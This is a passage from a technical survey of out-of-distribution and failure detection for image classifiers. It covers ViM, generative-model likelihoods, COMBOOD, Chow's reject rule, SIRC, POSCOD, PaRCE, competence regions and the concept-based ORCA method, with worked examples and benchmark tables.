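The nearest-neighbour score beats energy by about four points on average, but only because of its results on textures. Energy is better on the other three collections and has the higher average AUROC, 0.862 against 0.844. Some of the errors on scenes may not be errors, since Wang and colleagues report that many images in these SUN and Places collections are indistinguishable from ImageNet images.

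The method improved most when Sun and colleagues retrained the network with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. Its average FPR95 was then 38.5%, compared with 63.2% for Mahalanobis distance on the same retrained network. Keeping only 1% of the stored training features raised the method's FPR95 only slightly, to 39.2%, so memory and search time need not be obstacles. But a developer who can't retrain the classifier won't get most of this benefit.

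Comparing results across papers is less reliable than comparing them within one paper. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet, Sun and colleagues report an FPR95 of 70.5% for Mahalanobis distance on textures. Wang and colleagues report 25.2% for the same score and type of network. They removed four texture categories that overlap with ImageNet, but that change seems too small to explain the gap. Differences in the trained weights or in the calculation may matter as much here as the choice of score.

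### ViM: what lies outside the main directions

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, adds a measure of unfamiliarity to the logits as though it were one more class. Training features tend to vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and an image with a large component outside them is unusual. Wang and colleagues first shift the origin of feature space so that the logits need no constant term. The calculation then has four steps:

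1. Find the D directions in which the training features have the largest spread. For BiT, D is 1,000.
2. For a new image, compute the residual r(x), the length of the part of its feature vector that lies outside those directions.
3. Multiply it by a constant to get a virtual logit, z₀ = α·r(x). The constant α is the average maximum logit on training images divided by their average residual, which puts z₀ on the same scale as the real logits.
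4. Apply softmax to z₀ and the real logits together. The probability assigned to z₀ is the OOD score:

ViM(x) = exp(z₀) / (exp(z₀) + Σₖ exp(zₖ))

In the earlier two-dimensional example, if the first feature is the only main direction, (6, 0) has a residual of 0 and (0, 2) has a residual of 2.

Two images can both have logits 10, 2 and 1, and so the same MSP of 0.9995. If α is 5 and their residuals are 1.2 and 2.4, their virtual logits are 6 and 12, and their ViM scores are 0.02 and 0.88. A detector can therefore reject the second image while accepting the first. Ranking images by ViM gives the same order as ranking them by z₀ − log Σₖ exp(zₖ), which is the virtual logit plus the energy.

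The AUROC scores for separating in-distribution from out-of-distribution images with BiT indicate that the two parts detect different images. OpenImage-O is a varied set of photographs that people checked one by one, and ImageNet-O consists of images selected because they fool detectors.

| Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.848 | 0.811 | 0.845 | 0.636 |
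| Residual alone | 0.806 | 0.977 | 0.768 | 0.816 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.831 | 0.973 | 0.857 | 0.804 |
| ViM | 0.915 | 0.989 | 0.893 | 0.839 |

ViM beats both of its parts on every collection. On iNaturalist, though, two other scores do better than ViM. The better of the two compares an image's softmax probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class, and it reaches 0.930. Wang and colleagues suggest that the residual carries little information on iNaturalist because its images have the smallest average residual of the four collections. Telling an unknown plant from a known one depends on fine differences between classes, which the residual ignores. Shin and Kim compute a residual distance separately for each class.

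On the transformer ViT-B/16, ViM's lead nearly disappeared. Its average AUROC was 0.962, compared with 0.960 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.949 for energy. The network's developers had first trained it on ImageNet-21K, which has many more categories than the final list of labels. Some of the "unknown" classes may have been among those categories, so the network may have already learned useful features for them.

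### Modelling the images themselves

All these distances rely on features that the classifier learned for another purpose. A generative model avoids this by learning a probability density p(x) over the images themselves, without labels. The system would then reject any image with a low density, an idea that goes back at least to 1994.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with several kinds of model. They studied flow models most closely, which transform an image x into a vector z = f(x) with a simple known density, using steps that can be reversed. The density of the image follows exactly:

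log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The second term, the volume term, accounts for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around x. Researchers usually report the result in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values in the image, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

A flow model called Glow, trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 on house numbers, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the model rated the average house number about 3,300 bits more likely than the average CIFAR-10 image. Glow trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing (1.83 bits per dimension against 2.96). The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few odd images can't explain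 the difference. Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, showed the same reversal.

*The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) argues that a distribution mismatch makes the house-number dataset misleading for generative models, but this cannot fully explain the effect, which also occurs with clothing and digit images. The effect does not work in both directions, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

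#### Why unfamiliar images can look likely

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the reversal came from the volume term, which was higher for house numbers and outweighed the lower density of their transformed vectors. But the reversal remained when they trained a version of Glow with the same volume term for every image. They attribute the reversal in that version to the location and variance of the two data sets and the curvature of the model's density.

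A one-dimensional example shows how variance affects density. Suppose a model has learned that a pixel value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Familiar values have an average log density of −1.42 under this model. Values from another source with the same mean but a variance of only 0.1 average −0.97, because they cluster near the peak. Across 3,072 independent pixel values, the difference adds up to nearly 1,400. In the reverse case, a model that has learned the narrow distribution gives the wider data a lower density.

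A related explanation is that a high likelihood may reflect an image's simplicity more than its familiarity. A density model can serve as a compressor, and −log₂ p(x) is roughly the number of bits it would need to store the image x. Plain pictures with smooth backgrounds take few bits under almost any reasonable model. This suggests subtracting the number of bits a general-purpose compressor needs for the same image from −log₂ p(x). What remains is closer to the part that depends on the training data.

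*SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) starts from the difference between density and typicality. In a normal distribution with 3,072 independent dimensions of variance 1, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies near a thin shell of radius √3072, or about 55, because there is far more space at that distance. An image with an unusually high likelihood can therefore be atypical, so a detector should reject unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones.

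A two-sided test would catch the house numbers, which average 2.39 bits when 3.46 is normal. It is less effective when unfamiliar images have nearly the usual likelihood. For example, the Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on ImageNet gave CIFAR images only modestly higher likelihoods than ImageNet images.

Barkley and colleagues propose a statistic that uses the shape of the density instead of its height:

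T(x) = ‖∇ log p(x)‖² / κ(x)

The numerator of T(x) is the squared slope of the log density, and κ(x) measures the log density's curvature. For the normal distribution above, T(x) = ‖x‖²/3072, which is close to 1 on the shell and 0 at the centre. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, already estimates the slope, so T(x) requires little extra computation.

The value of T(x) for ordinary images varies between models and data sets. Barkley and colleagues therefore record its distribution on ID images and flag images whose values are rare in that distribution. On four image collections, they report AUROCs close to those of the strongest diffusion-based detectors, while using about a tenth of the model evaluations that most such methods need. They also found that the data used to train the diffusion model, which can differ from the ID data, strongly affected results on images.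 Earlier repairs scored how well a model reconstructs an image, but they depend on carefully limiting how much information can pass through the model.

### Results on OpenOOD

Results on OpenOOD, the benchmark introduced earlier, favour nearest neighbours over class means, and some of the newest methods combine the two. Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, take the nearest-neighbour distance from rescaled last-layer features. They compute the Mahalanobis distance from a much simpler description of the image, the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer of the network. These extremes restore some of the information about size that rescaling removes. If d₁ is the first distance and d₂ the second, the score is

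−√n · log d₁ + log [exp(−d₂²/2) / √det(2πΣ′)]

where n is the number of features and Σ′ is the covariance matrix with a constant added to its diagonal to keep the calculation stable. The two parts get equal weight, which spares the developer from choosing weights but may not suit every data set.

The table gives their AUROCs for separating ID from OOD images. The Mahalanobis column is the method of Lee and colleagues.

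| Training data | OOD group | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.775 | 0.586 | 0.906 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.930 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.798 | 0.554 | 0.802 | 0.788 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.785 | 0.727 | 0.824 | 0.859 |
| ImageNet | near | 0.732 | 0.683 | 0.808 | 0.814 |
| ImageNet | far | 0.944 | 0.892 | 0.980 | 0.984 |

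Rajasekaran and colleagues claim in their abstract that COMBOOD beats the state of the art on both near and far OOD, but on CIFAR-100 it does worse than plain nearest neighbours on near OOD. Its far-OOD advantage on CIFAR-100 comes mainly from house numbers, where AUROC rises from 0.842 to 0.977, and it does worse than nearest neighbours on handwritten digits and scenes. The comparison also leaves out MSP, energy and ViM, so it can't show whether distance is better than confidence.

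The ImageNet rows follow an older version of OpenOOD that put OpenImage-O in the near group. Version 1.5 moved it to the far group. In the older version, the far group contains only textures and handwritten digits, and nearly every method separates digits from photographs. On ImageNet-O, which is in the near group, ODIN scored 0.415, worse than guessing, while nearest neighbours scored 0.754.

### When distance, probability and gradient scores lead

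A broader comparison, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, suggests that the best type of score depends on how the network learned its features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) tested a large set of scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a transformer pre-trained on a large data set and then fine-tuned. The ID data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 with fine or coarse labels, and TinyImageNet.

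They sorted OOD collections into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the ID data in the features of CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text. These groups don't match OpenOOD's. For instance, house numbers are in the middle group when the ID data is CIFAR-10 and in the far group when it is TinyImageNet.

For OOD detection, they compared unfamiliar images only with ID images that the classifier got right, so flagging ordinary errors could not improve a score's results. They measured AURC and AUGRC, ranked the scores in each test, and treated scores as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. The leading groups were as follows.

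| Network | Ordinary errors | Near OOD | Middle and far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, from scratch | MSP and generalised entropy | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM |
| Transformer, fine-tuned | MSP and several entropy scores | GradNorm, kernel PCA | GradNorm, kernel PCA |

NNGuide uses the nearest training features, fDBD uses the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, and CTM uses the angle between an image's features and those typical of each class. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient computed from the network's output. Kernel PCA measures how badly an image's features fit a curved version of the main subspace, which makes it similar to ViM's residual. ViM was often among the best methods on the transformer for near and far OOD, but not for the middle group.

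Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use neural collapse, a pattern that can emerge late in training, to explain the difference between networks. The features of each class cluster tightly around their mean, the class means spread out at equal angles, and the classifier's weights line up with them. The features of an ID image then point almost exactly towards one class mean, while those of an unfamiliar image are more likely to fall between means. CTM and NNGuide did well on the convolutional network trained on TinyImageNet, which came close to this pattern. The fine-tuned transformer's classes were less compact, which makes distance to a class mean a poorer guide to unfamiliarity.

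The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The two networks differ in architecture, in pre-training and in whether they were trained from scratch, any of which could explain the different rankings. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge that they did not fully check for overlap between the transformer's pre-training data and the OOD classes.

Even how to use the main subspace depends on the score. ViM relies on the part of the features outside this subspace, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier improved several other scores by discarding that part first. For the convolutional network, discarding it made the angles that CTM and NNGuide use more informative. For the transformer, keeping only the main directions of the predicted class helped, especially with GradNorm.

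No score in these studies is best on every network and every kind of unfamiliar image. Rajasekaran and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of the MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance across three training sets and seven OOD collections, which also found that none was consistently best. Distance scores are most useful for images such as textures, whose features differ from the training data in ways that don't show up in the logits. On ordinary errors, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that probability scores did best for both networks. A familiar-looking image near the boundary between two classes can be close to the training data and still get the wrong label, so its distance gives little warning of the error.

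## The view that the target should be the model's own errors

Someone relying on a classifier needs to know whether its answer for a given picture is right. According to the failure view, unfamiliarity matters only as one cause of error, alongside ambiguous images and known classes that the network learned badly. A correct answer about a bear in fog is still useful, and calling an ordinary bear an ape can do as much harm as calling a meerkat an ape.

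The usual tests of OOD detection count a rejected ID image as a false alarm even if the classifier misclassified it. Detectors often reject such images, so these tests can make detectors look less useful than they are, as Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) point out in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*. They study a task in which the system should reject both OOD images and ID images that the classifier gets wrong.

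### Chow's rule

The theory of when a classifier should abstain is much older than deep learning. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rejection rule for a system that knows the true class probabilities. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs d. If the top class has probability m, answering costs 1 − m on average, so the system should abstain when

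1 − m > d, or equivalently m < 1 − d

If a mistake costs £100 and a human check costs £20, d is 0.2, and the system should answer only when m is at least 0.8. If the probabilities are accurate, no other rule achieves the same error rate while rejecting fewer images. DOCTOR approximates this rule using odds, since an error probability above d is equivalent to odds of error above d/(1 − d).

When some mistakes are worse than others, the system should compare d with the expected loss of its answer. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) also traces this version of the rule to Chow. Suppose mistaking a bear for an ape has a loss of 5, and the classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.9 for "ape" and 0.1 for "bear". Answering "ape" then has an expected loss of 0.5, so if d is 0.2, the system should abstain even though it is 90% confident.

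Real classifiers only estimate these probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in the estimates can make Chow's rule suboptimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, if a classifier's confidence is 0.1 too high for "bear" but not for "ape", the thresholds should be 0.9 for "bear" and 0.8 for "ape".

### Trust Score and ConfidNet

Two methods try to judge answers better than the softmax does. Jiang, Kim and colleagues proposed the Trust Score in 2018. It compares the image's distance from the predicted class with its distance from the nearest other class:

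trust = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

The method first discards the training images in the sparsest parts of each class, so that outliers don't distort the distances. If a classifier predicts "bear" for an image that is 2 units from the bears and 6 from the apes, the Trust Score is 3. If the distances are swapped, the score is 0.33, which suggests an error however high the softmax probability is. A detector that measures only the distance to the nearest training image would treat the two cases alike, because that distance is 2 in both.

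The Trust Score also tends towards 1 for images far from all the training data. Suppose an image is 100 units from the closest bear, and that bear is 4 units from an ape. The image is at most 104 units from the nearest ape, so its score is at most 1.04. But an image of an unknown class still gets a high score if its features fall among those of the bears.

ConfidNet, which Corbière, Thome and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a second network that learns to predict the probability the classifier gave the true class. Suppose the classifier sees a picture of a bear and gives probabilities of 0.6 for "ape", 0.3 for "bear" and 0.1 for "cat". The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.6, but ConfidNet's training target is 0.3. The target equals the MSP when the classifier is right and is at most 0.5 when it is wrong.

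The true class is unknown when the system is in use, so ConfidNet estimates the target from the classifier's features. If the classifier gets nearly all of its training images right, ConfidNet has few errors to learn from. The training images also give ConfidNet no examples of what to output for an unknown class.

### A rule for known and unknown classes

Chow's rule assumes that every image belongs to a known class. The earlier formula for competence drops this assumption. Let q be the probability that an image is ID, and let m be the probability of the top class if it is. If every OOD image belongs to an unknown class, the formula reduces to

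P(right) = q × m

This is the chain rule of probability, so it doesn't assume that familiarity and confidence are independent. The expected loss from answering is now 1 − qm, and the system should abstain when qm < 1 − d. If q is 0.9 and m is 0.8, the answer has a 0.72 chance of being right. The table assumes d is 0.25, so the system answers only if this chance is at least 0.75.

| Image | q | m | Chance of being right | Decision |
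|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and familiar | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 | answer |
| Slightly unusual, slightly ambiguous | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | abstain |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.59 | abstain |
| Unfamiliar, confident answer | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | abstain |

Confidence supplies m, and a novelty detector can supply q. With the same cut-off of 0.75, a system using only confidence would accept the second and fourth images, and one using only the novelty detector would accept the second and third.

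Ranking images by confidence can even put them in the wrong order. Suppose one image has a 0.4 chance of being an ape, a 0.1 chance of being a bear and a 0.5 chance of being something else. A classifier trained only on apes and bears rescales the first two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. Another image has a 0.6 chance of being an ape and a 0.4 chance of being a bear. The second image has the lower maximum softmax probability (MSP), 0.6 against 0.8, but the label "ape" is more likely to be right for it (0.6 against 0.4). Narasimhan and colleagues prove that in some cases no threshold on the MSP gives the right decisions.

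They and Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derive optimal rules of the same general form. The system should abstain when

(1 − m) + w · p_out(x)/p_in(x) > t

Here p_in and p_out are the probability densities of ID and OOD images, w reflects the importance of rejecting OOD images, and t is a threshold. Setting w to zero gives Chow's rule, so confidence alone is optimal when rejecting OOD images doesn't matter. If only OOD detection matters, the first term disappears and the optimal system thresholds the density ratio, which measures novelty alone.

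The product rule is the case in which accepting an unknown class costs the same as any other error. Rearranging qm < 1 − d gives

(1 − m) + (1 − d)(1 − q)/q > d

For the image with q = 0.9 and m = 0.8, the left side is 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.11 = 0.28, which is above 0.25, so the system again abstains. If accepting an unknown class is ten times as bad as an ordinary error, the product qm is not enough to decide whether to answer. An image with q = 0.97 and m = 0.85 has a 0.82 chance of a right answer, but the expected loss from answering is 0.97 × 0.15 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.45.

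### What the combined rule assumes

The value of q depends on both the image and how common OOD images are. Suppose an image's density is three times as high under the ID distribution as under the OOD one. Then q is 0.9 if 25% of incoming images are OOD, and 0.75 if 50% are. With m at 0.8, the chance of a right answer drops from 0.72 to 0.60, although neither the image nor the classifier has changed.

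Franc and colleagues define a goal that avoids this dependence. The user chooses the minimum share of ID images that the system must accept, and the system minimises a weighted average of its error rate on accepted ID images and the share of OOD images it accepts. Neither quantity depends on how common OOD images are, although the number of errors users see still does.

Covariate shift is a larger problem, because the product is only a lower bound on competence when some answers on OOD images are right. If the OOD images are known classes in fog and the classifier gets 80% of them right, the chance of a right answer for the earlier image is 0.80 instead of 0.72, and the system should answer. The two formal versions have the same limitation, since they penalize every accepted OOD image, even when the answer is right. Counting only unknown classes as OOD would solve the problem in principle,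 but m would then have to be accurate in fog too.

### Combining two scores in practice

Xia and Bouganis proposed SIRC, short for Softmax Information Retaining Combination, in 2022. It combines the MSP with a second score s(x) that tends to be higher for familiar images:

SIRC(x) = −(1 − MSP) · (1 + exp(−b(s(x) − a)))

The second score, s(x), can be the sum of the absolute feature values or the negative of ViM's residual. The constants a and b come from the mean and spread of s(x) on ID images. When s(x) is well above a, the last factor is close to 1 and the ranking follows the MSP. When s(x) is low, the factor grows and magnifies any uncertainty in the classifier's prediction.

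For example, an image with an MSP of 0.9 scores −0.10 if b(s − a) is 3 and −0.84 if it is −2. With an MSP of 0.9999, the score is only −0.0008 even if b(s − a) is −2. SIRC therefore tends to accept near-certain answers on unfamiliar images, whereas the optimal rule adds the two terms and can reject an image at any level of confidence.

Using the optimal rule requires an estimate of p_out, which ID images alone can't provide. Franc and colleagues prove that no method trained only on ID data can get arbitrarily close to the best rule for every possible OOD distribution, however much data it has. Such methods must rely on assumptions about unfamiliar images, such as that they lie far from the training data.

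Their own method, POSCOD, also uses an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD images, which a developer might record while the system is in use. It trains a simple classifier on the network's features to tell the known ID images from the mixture, and uses that classifier to estimate the density ratio. The table gives results for an ImageNet ResNet-50. The measure is the weighted risk defined above, with equal weight on the two kinds of failure, averaged over all shares of accepted ID images. SSB-hard and NINCO both contain images from unknown classes, and SSB-hard's classes are close to ImageNet's.

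| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 17.5% | 13.6% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| Estimated density ratio | 14.3% | 16.7% | 12.7% | 13.2% | 15.7% |
| SIRC with MSP and density ratio | 14.3% | 12.7% | 8.0% | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| Sum of 1 − MSP and weighted density ratio | 6.4% | 7.4% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| MSP and ODIN, added | 17.4% | 13.5% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 11.0% |

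Combining the density ratio with the MSP gives a far lower risk than either alone, which is strong evidence that the two signals catch different failures. However, POSCOD learned the ratio from other images in the same OOD collection used to test it. Combining the MSP with ODIN's score instead, which doesn't have this advantage, barely improves on the MSP alone.

SIRC's weaker results partly reflect its settings. In a related experiment, Franc and colleagues learned the density ratio from labelled OOD images and tuned both SIRC and the sum on the test data. SIRC's risk on SSB-hard was then 6.6%, compared with 5.9% for the sum, and SIRC did slightly better than the sum on NINCO.

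Narasimhan and colleagues tested the additive rule without any OOD training images, using existing novelty scores in place of the density ratio. They measured risk averaged over abstention rates, weighting accepted OOD images three times as heavily as ID errors. With ViM's residual and an ImageNet network, the rule beat the MSP on five of eight OOD collections. It reduced the risk from the MSP's 0.241 to 0.145 for photographs of faces but increased it from 0.325 to 0.378 for ImageNet-O.

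With the sum of absolute feature values as the novelty score instead, the rule did worse than the MSP on all eight collections. Yet the same score improved on the MSP in every test with a CIFAR-100 network. The optimal formula helps only if the novelty score behaves enough like a density ratio on the developer's network, and the developer can't check this without OOD images.

### PaRCE

*PaRCE* applies the product rule and estimates q with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Its encoder has the same architecture as the classifier and learns from the same images. A poor reconstruction suggests that features of this kind don't capture the picture well. The method has five steps:

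1. For each class c, record the mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c of the reconstruction error on held-out ID images.
2. For a new image with reconstruction error ℓ, compute 1 − Φ((ℓ − 2μ_c)/σ_c − z) for each class, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. Average these values, weighted by the softmax probabilities, to get q.
4. Multiply q by the MSP.
5. Choose the constant z so that the average score on the held-out images matches the classifier's accuracy on them.

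Suppose every class has a mean error of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and z is 1. An image with an error of 10 has a q of almost 1, one with an error of 22 has a q of 0.5, and one with an error of 24 has a q of 0.16. If all three have an MSP of 0.8, their competence scores are 0.80, 0.40 and 0.13.

This q measures how unusual the reconstruction error would be for an ID image. It doesn't depend on what OOD images look like or how common they are, so it isn't the probability the combined rule requires. Step 5 also matches only the average on ID images. If the MSP is overconfident, step 5 lowers q to compensate, even on familiar images. The procedure doesn't ensure that a score of 0.4 on an unfamiliar image means a 40% chance of being right.

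The experiments used three data sets from settings where a robot or vehicle might navigate. The OOD moon images included astronauts and buildings, which were absent from the training images. The OOD set for German speed-limit signs contained 20 km/h signs, which the classifier had never seen. The OOD park photographs showed the area around a pavilion, whereas the training photographs showed only forest and grass. The table gives AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones on ID images, and for separating right answers from OOD images.

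| Data | Comparison | MSP | MSP with adjusted temperature | Nearest neighbour | PaRCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | right against wrong | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Moon | right against OOD | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Signs | right against wrong | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Signs | right against OOD | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Park | right against wrong | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
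| Park | right against OOD | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

PaRCE is better at detecting unfamiliar images than at detecting ordinary errors. On the park images, multiplying by q makes PaRCE worse than the plain MSP at finding errors, probably because reconstruction error varies for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right. On the signs, multiplying by q adds nothing to the MSP, possibly because a 20 km/h sign looks so much like the others that the autoencoder rebuilds it almost as well.

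PaRCE also separates misclassified ID images from OOD images, with AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.99. This could help diagnose a problem, but a system that should reject both groups doesn't need to tell them apart.

In a further experiment, the researchers changed the saturation, contrast, brightness, pixelation or noise of ID images, all forms of covariate shift. They sorted the changes by whether accuracy stayed high (at least 90%), was medium or was low (under 50%). PaRCE separated the high-accuracy images from the low-accuracy ones with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.87, while the best other method reached 0.68 on the moon images, 0.81 on the signs and 0.70 on the park images.

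These results are better than one would expect from a formula that leaves out correct OOD answers. Heavy alterations raise reconstruction error and also cause more mistakes, so the score can fall along with accuracy even if its value is wrong. But the test compares groups of altered images, not individual answers. A score could do well by measuring how heavily an image was altered, without identifying which answers are right at a given level of alteration.

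### Competence regions

Domain generalisation studies covariate shift. Researchers train a classifier on several kinds of picture, such as photographs, paintings and sketches, and test it on a new kind, such as cartoons, with the same classes. Nearly every test image is then OOD, so a perfect shift detector would reject almost all of them. In *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) instead tried to accept the images on which the classifier was still reliable.

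They compute a score s(x) that should rise as the classifier becomes less reliable, and define the competence region as all images with s(x) ≤ α. Unlike a model's scope, which contains exactly the images the model classifies correctly, this region depends on the score and the threshold α. They require accuracy inside the region to fall steadily as α rises.

Developers don't have images from the new domain when they choose α. Müller and colleagues therefore set it at the 95th percentile of scores on ID validation images, so that the region includes 95% of those images. They tested nine scores and nine classifiers on 32 tasks from six data sets, for a total of 2,592 combinations. The scores included the MSP, the maximum logit, energy, ViM and the distance to the nearest training image.

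The table shows median results for two of the scores. "Gain" is the increase in accuracy, in percentage points, when the system answers only for images inside the region, and "coverage" is the share of images from the new domain that fall inside it.

| Data | MSP: gain | MSP: coverage | Nearest neighbour: gain | Nearest neighbour: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 7 | 84% | 11 | 66% |
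| OfficeHome (household objects) | 8 | 84% | 8 | 82% |
| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 2 | 93% | 2 | 87% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 4 | 85% | 32 | 37% |
| DomainNet (six styles of image) | 3 | 94% | 4 | 85% |
| SVIRO (car interiors) | 4 | 60% | 4 | 28% |

The nearest-neighbour score usually rejects more images at this threshold, so its larger gains don't necessarily mean that it ranks answers better. On SVIRO both scores gain 4 points, but the MSP keeps more than twice as many images. When Müller and colleagues varied the threshold on PACS and TerraIncognita, ViM and the maximum logit had similar trade-offs between accuracy and coverage.

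Mahalanobis distance, a mixture of normal distributions and a reconstruction error in feature space usually gave much smaller gains in accuracy than the other measures of unfamiliarity. On DomainNet, their median gain was −1 point, so accuracy was typically lower inside the competence region than over all the images. Classifiers trained to cope with new domains were no more accurate inside their competence regions than a classifier with ordinary training.

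A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also doesn't guarantee normal accuracy on a new domain. With nearest-neighbour scores, median accuracy on accepted images equalled ID accuracy on PACS and SVIRO but was 13 points lower on OfficeHome. Müller and colleagues therefore tried setting the threshold by error probability. They used ID images to estimate how the probability of an error rises with the score, then accepted an image only if its estimated probability was no higher than the classifier's overall ID error rate.

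With ViM, the method usually restored ID accuracy, but coverage was low. With the maximum logit, it kept more images but often fell short of ID accuracy, especially on TerraIncognita. The method assumes that a given score corresponds to the same error probability in the new domain as in the original one. In at least one VLCS domain, no threshold on any score reached ID accuracy.

All of these are closed-world tests, in which every image belongs to a known class. For open-world tests, Müller and colleagues added images of unknown classes, up to 25% of the test images. The gains for ViM and nearest neighbours then grew more than those for the MSP and maximum logit. A statistical analysis across data sets and classifiers confirmed the trend for ViM, but the results for nearest neighbours varied too much for a firm conclusion.

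Part of this growth comes from the share of test images that belong to unknown classes, which the classifier always gets wrong. If it gets 80% of known-class images right and 20% of the test images belong to unknown classes, its overall accuracy is 64%. Rejecting all the unknown-class images and no others raises accuracy to 80% without removing any errors on known classes. Müller and colleagues found that ViM and nearest neighbours also removed many wrong answers on known classes, but rejected many right ones too. Scores based on logits or probabilities kept more of the right answers but let more errors through.

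## The view that the reasons behind an answer should be checked

Confidence measures how much higher a classifier scores one class than the others. An explanation describes which parts of the image led to that score, such as a bear's face or the trees behind it. Supporters of the reasons view want a system to check these reasons too, because a classifier can be confident, and even right, for reasons that will fail on the next image.

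Suppose 95% of the bears in a data set stand in forests and 95% of the apes sit in enclosures. A classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of the test images right. At a wildlife park where both animals appear equally often in forests and enclosures, it gets 50% right. Its confidence may stay high because the backgrounds are as clear as before, and a novelty detector may not flag the images because the animals and places are all familiar. An explanation showing that the answers depend on the background could reveal the problem while most answers are still right.

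On the reasons view, a classifier should be competent and also reach its answers for good reasons. A classifier that identifies animals by their background correctly labels a bear in a forest, and a perfect failure detector accepts the answer. The reasons view still treats the answer as suspect, because the same classifier would label the same bear an ape in an enclosure.

However, background can be good evidence. A blurred shape on open water is more likely to be a ship than a lorry, and a classifier that ignored the water would make more mistakes. A check that rejected every answer based on background would also reject all of the bear classifier's answers, including the 95% that are right on the original data. Whether a reason is bad depends on where the system will operate, so an explanation of a single answer isn't enough to judge it.

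### Three uses of an explanation

Papers on explanations and detection pursue three aims, which need different evidence.

| Use of the explanation | Decision or question | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Detection signal | Should the system accept this answer? | The score ranks right answers above wrong ones, or ID images above OOD ones |
| Account of a detector's decision | Why did this image get a low score? | The explanation identifies what lowered the score |
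| Aid to a person | Should I rely on this answer? | People accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones |

Success at one of these doesn't imply success at another. A score can rank answers well even if the picture that comes with it is misleading, and an explanation can accurately describe a poor detector. A person can also find an accurate explanation convincing without making better decisions, so only studies with people can test whether explanations improve decisions.

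### ORCA: do the best-matching concepts agree?

*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) uses explanations to detect failures. Its method, ORCA (Ordinal Ranking of Concept Activation), works with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give matching images and texts similar vectors. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's vector with the vector for each class name. The logit for each class is 100 times the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

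ORCA replaces each class name with K short descriptions of visible features. For a camel, these might include "humps on back" and "shaggy coat". The method has four steps:

1. Collect K concepts for each class. For data sets with few classes, Nguyen and colleagues asked the language model GPT-3.5 for suggestions and picked the ten most distinctive by hand. For ImageNet they chose 25 per class from an existing collection, keeping those that best matched images of the class.
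2. Compare a new image with all the concepts of all the classes, which for ImageNet means 25,000 comparisons.
3. Rank the concepts by similarity and keep the top K.
4. Count how many of these belong to each class. The class with the most is the answer, and its share of the K places is the confidence.

If 20 of the top 25 concepts belong to "camel", the answer is "camel" with a confidence of 0.8. Confidence is low when the top concepts are spread across many classes.

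A second version of ORCA gives more weight to higher places. The concept in place i gets the weight

wᵢ = log(1 + rᵢ) / Σⱼ log(1 + rⱼ)

where r is K for the top place and falls to 1 for the last. Suppose K is 4 and the top concepts belong, in order, to bear, bear, ape and bear. The weights are 0.34, 0.29, 0.23 and 0.14, so the confidence in "bear" is 0.77. If the ape concept came first, it would be 0.66. The counting version gives 0.75 in both cases.

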